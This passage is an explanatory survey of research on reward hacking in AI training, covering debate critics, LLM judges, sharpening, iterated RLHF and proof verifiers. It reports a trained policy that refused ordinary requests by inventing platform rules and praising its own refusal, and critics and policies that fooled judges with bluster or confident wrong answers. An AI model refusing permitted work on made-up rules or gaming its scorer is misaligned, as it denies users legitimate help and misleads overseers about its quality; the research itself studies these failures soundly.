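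The 45% figure is imprecise because it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run on true answers. The team reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

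The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, members of the team say the critic used bold type and capital letters to demand that the judge reject the solution. When the team didn't limit the length of critiques, the critic hacked the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The main runs therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

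The team then trained a critic on true labels to see what was limiting it. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, which suggests that the judge was a large part of the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training and, according to the DeepMind team, found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

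The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessments to fewer than 50 words, which made hacking faster. With this weaker judge, a critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critique alone. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, as RLHF labellers do, led to faster hacking than asking it about one solution at a time.

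*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a similar result from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver became more accurate even as their critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

This is possible because training only needs right solutions to score higher than wrong ones on average. Suppose the critic's bluster cuts the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 30% for right solutions and from 20% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but their average score is still three times that of wrong ones. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret. The DeepMind team notes that Wells and colleagues' policy had largely mastered its problems before training, and that they had weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore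 have come from the policy learning to work within that limit.

### When acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much less benefit from training against a judge. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K. The training covered 12 pairings of these policies with eight judges and used no KL penalty. Each judge was shown a problem and a solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

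The table gives results for six of the pairings after 150 training steps, as percentages of 200 new problems.

| Judge | Policy | Right answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61 → 59 | 69 → 90 |
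| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average in any pairing, even at its best point during training. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the test could have missed small gains.

Wang then used the same recipe but rewarded the policies for correct answers. On 500 new problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges probably caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not have caused its lack of progress. But its accuracy stayed at about 32% with this reward, so the judges did cause its earlier collapses.

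Of 220 wrong answers that had fooled a judge, most were fluent, confident solutions that a hurried marker might also pass. The policies didn't pose as the judge or use any other obvious trick. They set up the problem wrongly in 127 of the answers, made an arithmetic slip in 54 and misread a quantity in 28. In one typical answer, which the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

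### Sharpening

Accuracy did rise on the answers the policies wrote during training. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the smaller policy's training answers went from 23% to 47% correct. This is consistent with the table because the two measurements generated answers differently. During training, the policy samples at random, so it often gives less probable answers. The test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives roughly the policy's most probable answer.

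The early rise was mostly sharpening: the policy's samples became more concentrated on answers it already favoured. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers. If training raises the 40% to 90%, a random sample is right much more often, but the policy's favourite answer hasn't changed. If the favourite answer is wrong, sharpening makes a random sample less likely to be right.

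Wang checked for sharpening by testing policies after 50 training steps with both random sampling and greedy decoding. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of random samples rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one. Greedy accuracy rose by 0.4 and 3.5 points, both within the margin of error. Policies trained on true answers also mostly sharpened in their first 50 steps, so sharpening isn't a sign of reward hacking. By step 150, the larger of these policies had improved its greedy answers, but no judge-trained policy had detectably improved its own.

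Sharpening helps someone who samples only one answer. It is weaker evidence of outperforming a judge, because the policy could already have produced the same answers by majority vote. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how much of the benefit of training comes from sharpening. In 814 runs, they trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned half a point.

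The baseline for each trained model was the untrained model, sampled 32 times on each question. It gave its most common answer but abstained on the questions where its samples disagreed most, as often as the trained model did. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this baseline, and models trained by a much stronger judge scored 0.3 points higher. So training mostly taught the models to do in one attempt what they could already do in 32. The grader's knowledge of particular answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

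A judge with little knowledge can still be useful on these tasks. When Yue and Vance rewarded a model for matching the majority of its own earlier answers, without a judge or answer key, it did about as well on average as when they rewarded it using the key.

The judge's mistakes about a whole category of questions carried over much more strongly. One strict judge doubted answers about former states such as the Ottoman Empire. The untrained Llama model correctly named the capital of a former state in 12 of the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

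Yue and Vance showed that those few verdicts were the cause by taking a copy of a more lenient judge's verdicts and changing only the ones on the 12 answers. The model refused 5% of the new questions when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Trained models even refused to give most of the former-state capitals that their own judges would have accepted. A policy can therefore have a worse blind spot than its judge while its overall accuracy and abstention rate look normal.

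### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

The DeepMind judge was weaker than its policy and still helped, while most of Wang's judges were larger than their policies and did not help. A judge's usefulness must therefore depend on more than whether it is weaker than the policy.

One difference between the studies is how much their policies could improve. Rewards based on true answers raised the DeepMind policy's accuracy by more than 10 points, but Wang's larger policy gained only about half that, and the smaller one may not have gained anything. A judge is unlikely to produce an improvement that even perfect rewards don't.

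The judges also reached their verdicts differently. The DeepMind judge reasoned at length and voted eight times, which averages out some of its random mistakes. Wang's judges answered without reasoning. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much the procedure can matter. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers to GSM8K problems. The same model accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging.

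The policy's starting accuracy matters too. If a policy is right with probability $p$, the gap between how often the judge accepts its answers and how often they are right is

$$(1-p)\,\text{FPR} - p\,(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-p.$$

A policy that is usually wrong produces many more wrong answers that its judge could accept. Zhou trained a Qwen3 model on its own verdicts, using an answer format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy near 20%. The share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou let the model reason, it was right 84% of the time, and the share it accepted after training exceeded its accuracy by only 9 points. Wang's smaller policy started at 33% accuracy, about half that of the DeepMind policy.

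A high starting accuracy only limits how far a judge can overrate a policy, and the DeepMind policy still got worse after reaching 73%. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which best explains the different results.

### The judge's quality or the gap

Wang's main question was what determines how quickly and thoroughly a policy fools its judge. It could be the judge's own quality or the gap in ability between judge and policy. If the gap matters most, developers will need better judges with every new generation of policies, but if quality does, a judge that works for today's policies might also work for stronger ones.

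Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The gap was

$$\text{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so a larger gap means a judge that is better relative to its policy. If the gap were what mattered, a judge with a larger gap would hold out at least as long.

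The opposite happened in two comparisons that Wang chose in advance. In one, the smaller policy faced the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, with a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy faced the 7-billion-parameter one, with a gap of 1.49. The judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps with the larger gap and 90 with the smaller one. We would expect this if the judge's own quality mattered more.

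Across all 12 pairings, how thoroughly a policy fooled its judge had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. This also favours judge quality as the explanation, but Wang cautions that 12 pairings can't separate the two explanations statistically. There were only two policies, so the gap is the judge's AUC on another scale, minus one of two constants. Each pairing also had only two to four runs.

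Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool, but size predicted this poorly across families. By late in the smaller policy's training, the false-positive rate had risen 37% of the way to 100% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67% of the way with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% of the way with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

We can learn little from these results about judges that are weaker than their policies. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the policy's 61%. The DeepMind team did test weaker judges, and found that policies hacked them faster. But weakening a judge while keeping the policy the same both lowers the judge's quality and changes the gap between them, so this doesn't separate the explanations either.

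### Better by a stronger judge's measure

Many tasks have no correct answers to hold out for evaluation, so researchers often use a stronger judge instead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a team from Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model, as the stronger judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores on a scale from 0 to 9, used these smaller judges to train policies on general requests, and then scored the policies' responses with gpt-oss-120b.

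The policies eventually hacked all the judges that gave a score without reasoning, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger judges delayed the hacking and raised the peak of the large model's scores, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed far better. The large model's scores for policies trained against them kept rising throughout training, with a sharp increase after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

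The improvement wasn't real. The team read the answers of a Llama policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for a short essay on good habits, it replied that the platform's rules forbade writing essays, then invented a rule to that effect and praised its own refusal. The team found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected.

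The strategy also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, the policy beat the baseline model's answers about 90% of the time. The team repeatedly changed gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the strategy, but the model still gave the refusals high scores.

The judges' agreement with the large model on ordinary answers wouldn't have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. The reasoning judges had learned from the large model's written reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained against reasoning judges that hadn't learned from that reasoning earned high scores only from the judges that had trained them. The small judges may have copied the large model's weaknesses along with its reasoning,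 so a policy that learned to fool a small judge could fool the large model too.

### Larger judges for creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. It measured story quality with a 32-billion-parameter model. That model had been trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes, and it was right for 79% of new pairs. The judges learned from this model's choices, then compared pairs of stories that the policy wrote during its training.

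Judges larger than the policy still helped. With judges that gave only a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 when the judge had 4 billion parameters and 1719 when it had 14 billion. On the usual Elo scale, a 231-point lead means winning about 79% of comparisons. But the highest peak, 1736, came from an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, so a judge smaller than the policy wasn't necessarily a handicap.

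The study also offers some evidence on the gap, because it trained policies of different sizes against the same judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving a verdict, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. We would expect this if more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But larger policies also reached higher peaks, and the early decline didn't appear with the judge that gave only a verdict.

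Reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories, but they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. This seems to contradict the Meta and Yale study, where reasoning judges did better. In both studies, however, the large model measuring quality preferred policies trained with judges that worked the way it did. The large model in the Meta and Yale study reasoned before scoring, while the one in the story-writing study didn't. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that some of the advantage reflects preferences shared by the judges and the model measuring quality.

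The ratings are good evidence that larger judges train policies to score well with the 32-billion-parameter model, but much weaker evidence that the stories were better. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A different Qwen model also compared the best stories from policies trained with each kind of judge, and it chose the story from the policy whose judge didn't use reasoning in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

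## Whether updating or assisting the scorer raises the limit

The ceiling argument usually assumes that the scorer stays the same while the policy improves. Developers can change the scorer, but whether that helps depends on where its mistakes come from. If $q$ is an answer's true quality, $h$ the score that the labellers' judgement implies and $r$ the reward model's score, then

$$r - q = (r - h) + (h - q).$$

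The first bracket is the reward model's failure to match its labellers, which more labels can reduce. The second is the labellers' own error, which remains however many labels the same people provide. For example, if an examiner knows no statistics, training on more of her verdicts will only make the reward model copy her more closely.

### When the reward model stops matching its labellers

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality from Llama 2 7B, using questions from Stack Exchange. Beyond a certain point, starting with a better policy or using a better reward model no longer improved the result of reinforcement learning. To find out why, they had two of the policies answer 1,000 questions and asked people which of the two answers to each question was better. Their best reward model disagreed with the people on 35% of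 the pairs according to the abstract, or about 40% according to the main text, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of that mismatch probably reflects disagreement among people. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers disagreed on about a third of news summaries, so even a reward model that captured typical opinion perfectly could have a high mismatch rate. The mismatch was also measured before the policies went through reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether a reward model gets worse as its policy changes. But when Lu and colleagues removed the questions that caused mismatches, training worked better, which suggests at least some of the mismatch was harmful.

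In theory, a reward model should get less accurate as the policy trains. Suppose a reward model learns from short answers that longer is always better. If it can only represent a preference for longer or for shorter answers, more comparisons of short answers will never correct it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit to a later policy's, even with unlimited data.

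Measurements made during training are mixed. Wang's judges accepted more and more of their policies' wrong answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), by contrast, a judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The judge also scored a random right answer above a random wrong one about 96% of the time, although nobody had calibrated it on that policy's answers. So a scorer doesn't have to get worse as the policy changes, at least over 100 steps.

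One remedy needs no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving each comparison the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to write each of the two answers, the comparison counts 100 times. They report better final policies than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks, so the original labels contained useful information that ordinary training had missed. The method becomes less reliable as the policy moves further away, because a few comparisons end up with most of the weight. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster progress from continually adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers.

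### Collecting new labels in rounds

Iterated RLHF replaces the old comparisons or adds to them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe a round of it like this:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. Labellers pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers combine the new comparisons with the earlier ones, or use only the new ones.
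4. They train a new reward model on these comparisons.
5. They train a policy against the new reward model, starting from either the original reference policy or the latest policy.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the labellers and compared answers to 1,000 prompts. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round. For most versions of the method, gains diminished after the third round, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

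Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than the alternatives. This may be partly because the fourth reward model then learned from four times as many comparisons as the first. Restarting from the reference policy each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

The simulated labeller's preferences define true quality in this experiment, so the labeller can't be wrong. The results are good evidence that fresh labels help a reward model match its labellers, but they can't show what happens when the labellers are wrong.

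Fresh labels could even make the reward model worse. In an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people judging one trained policy's answers to reading questions did worse than chance. If developers had used those judgements to train the next reward model, most of the new labels would have been wrong.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) treats that experiment as an example of how a flawed reward can shift a policy into a more harmful style of behaviour. It also gives a favourable example, in which an extra reward for keeping to a requested length separated answers that would otherwise have tied. The resulting policy reasoned well and kept to the length. To correct a labeller's blind spot, the scorer must similarly start giving different scores to answers it used to score the same.

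### Information that the policy lacks

A scorer with outside information can judge answers it couldn't produce itself, just as a clerk who can't do algebra can mark an algebra exam with an answer key. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards use the consequences of an action as that information, and *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) uses source documents.

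A language model turned a collection of scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a marking scheme of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. A judge with 20 billion parameters also received the source passage and the marking scheme, and marked the answer on each criterion. The reward was the share of available marks that the answer earned.

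A marking scheme can give different scores to two answers that a pass-or-fail judge would fail. It also averages out some of the judge's random mistakes. If the judge's errors on eight equally weighted criteria are independent, the error in the overall score is typically about a third as large as the error on one criterion. Bhattarai and colleagues note that errors shared across criteria don't average out.

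On new questions, the policy's share of the marks rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a model that had learned from example answers. But the same judge marked the answers in training and in this test, and Bhattarai and colleagues didn't measure its agreement with people or with other judges. Some of the rise could therefore come from answers that score higher with this judge without being better.

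Benchmarks with known answers are more informative. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on competition mathematics. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model did no better than guessing, and part of the gain there may come from learning to answer in the expected format. These figures come from a single training run.

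### More checks, and critics that know where to look

A scorer can also check more thoroughly by reading an answer several times. If it has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it reads a proof, it has an 83% chance of finding that flaw in eight independent readings. But if it also reports an imaginary flaw in 5% of sound proofs on each reading, 64 such readings will produce at least one false alarm for 96% of sound proofs. Extra readings are useful only if the scorer can dismiss false alarms, and they don't help it find a flaw that it has no chance of noticing.

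Another approach is to train a critic to point out possible flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models on human-written critiques of summaries, then showed labellers eight model-written critiques for each summary. With this help, the labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54% without help, and rated those summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, down from 5.6.

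Labellers shown a list of critiques might accept bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The summary writers judged a similar share of the reported flaws to be valid, 71% with critiques and 73% without, so the critiques improved the labellers' judgement.

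Even so, the labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The models also seemed to recognise some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them, and larger models didn't clearly close that gap. The experiment didn't test whether the labellers' improved judgements would train a better policy.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a critic together. An answer is fully correct only if it passes the hardest test anyone could set for it, so the critic proposes one likely error, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside validator then checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

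In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training with a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%. The validator, which compared claims with Wikipedia, also produced these test scores, so they wouldn't reveal any mistakes it made consistently.

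In a programming experiment, continued training helped the critic keep finding errors. The share of a frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The final policies scored 92.1% and 93.3% on a benchmark of 164 problems, a difference of only two problems.

The effect of freezing the critic was easier to see in the biographies. With a frozen critic, a 4-billion-parameter policy got 82.5% of its claims right, slightly more than the 81.7% it reached with a learning critic. But it did so by making fewer claims. Its average number of correct claims fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8, whereas with the learning critic it rose to 21.6. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell slightly below the untrained model's. The critic can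 point the validator to likely errors, but the policy still depends on the validator to recognise them. DeepMind's debate experiment had no such validator, so the judge had to decide whether the critic's objections were sound.

### Training a prover and a verifier in turn

The most developed example of improving the scorer along with the policy comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to write proofs in ordinary language, which the proof checker Lean can't read. They also couldn't rely on comparing final answers with a key, because many proofs have no final answer and a faulty argument can reach a correct answer.

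They began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A sound and complete proof got 1, one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward for the prediction was

$$1 - |s' - s|,$$

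where $s'$ is its predicted score and $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to score the verifier's criticisms and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on those scores. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

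Next they trained the prover, using the verifier's score as the main reward. The prover also had to assess its own proof, and this assessment made up 24% of the reward. A prover that submits a worthless proof earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect, but can earn 0.24 if it admits the flaws and explains them correctly. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns the full reward of 1.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labels. At first, mathematicians labelled the proofs, using the verifier's criticisms as a guide. Later, the verifier assessed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted several times on each reported flaw. A proof received the lowest score the verifier had given it if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the assessments with that score, and 1 if it upheld none of the reported flaws. Shao and colleagues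 discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the new labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

The procedure works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. It trains the verifier to detect in one reading errors that previously took many. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, proofs containing it will receive a label of 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept them.

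Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs in three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computation. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Every proof of a fully solved problem passed all 64 assessments, and when the model failed, it could usually identify what was wrong.

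These results are good evidence that a learned verifier can guide a policy to excellent proofs, because the experts who graded the proofs were independent of the verifier. They are less informative about the benefit of alternately training the verifier and the policy, since they cover only the final model. They also don't show that the verifier became more reliable than the mathematicians whose scores it first learned from.

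### When a model is its own scorer

In the last two rounds, the DeepSeek system was close to teaching itself. Song and colleagues studied a simpler version of this, in which a model judges its own answers without expert scores. They had each model answer every question 128 times and judge each answer once, then kept the answers it rated well. The gap is the resulting gain in accuracy.

On grade-school mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap. A Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters was right 53.2% of the time, and keeping only the answers it accepted after reasoning raised this by 4.1 points. Combining judging methods often worked better than using one. For a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters, the best of three methods added 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three added 3.7.

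The gap didn't always appear where theory suggests it should. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but only the largest models benefited from this on four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model went from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter model didn't improve at all. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can confirm facts they can't supply. One possible explanation is that the wrong answers a model gives are the ones it rates most plausible, so it is especially bad at rejecting them.

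Song and colleagues then trained each model on the answers it had accepted and repeated the process. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Once a model gives only answers that it accepts, it has nothing left to filter out, as with any scorer that repeats its mistakes.

The models also lost some right answers that they used to find occasionally. After several rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to get at least one right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to get one in many attempts. This loss didn't occur when the researchers filtered the model's answers with an answer key. It still occurred when a 72-billion-parameter model did the judging, because on some questions training concentrated the smaller model's answers on wrong ones that the larger model also accepted.

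Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model can improve without outside information. They suppose that it scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Putting this score into the formula for the ideal RLHF policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

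This is sharpening, as in Wang's experiments. If a model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability of the first rises to 66% when β is 1 and to more than 99% when β is 0.1. The ranking of the answers never changes, so any gains end when the model always gives the answer that was most probable at the start.

A model may still have a lot to gain before then, because finding its most probable complete answer can be very hard, while calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. Across six tasks and seven models, this often beat greedy decoding, which only approximates the most probable answer. The method can find the most probable answer only if that answer is among the samples. If the model gives it 1% of the time, the method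 needs about 300 draws for a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid this requirement.

DeepSeekMath-V2 maintained the gap between its generator and verifier by checking each new proof much more thoroughly than a single verdict does, which kept supplying the verifier with training data. This works only while extra checks change the result. When Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same mathematics answers 64 times each, the larger models gave most answers nearly the same verdict every time. If that verdict is wrong, repeating the check won't correct it. Correcting it requires a different kind of check, such as the meta-verifier's review of each reported flaw, or outside information.
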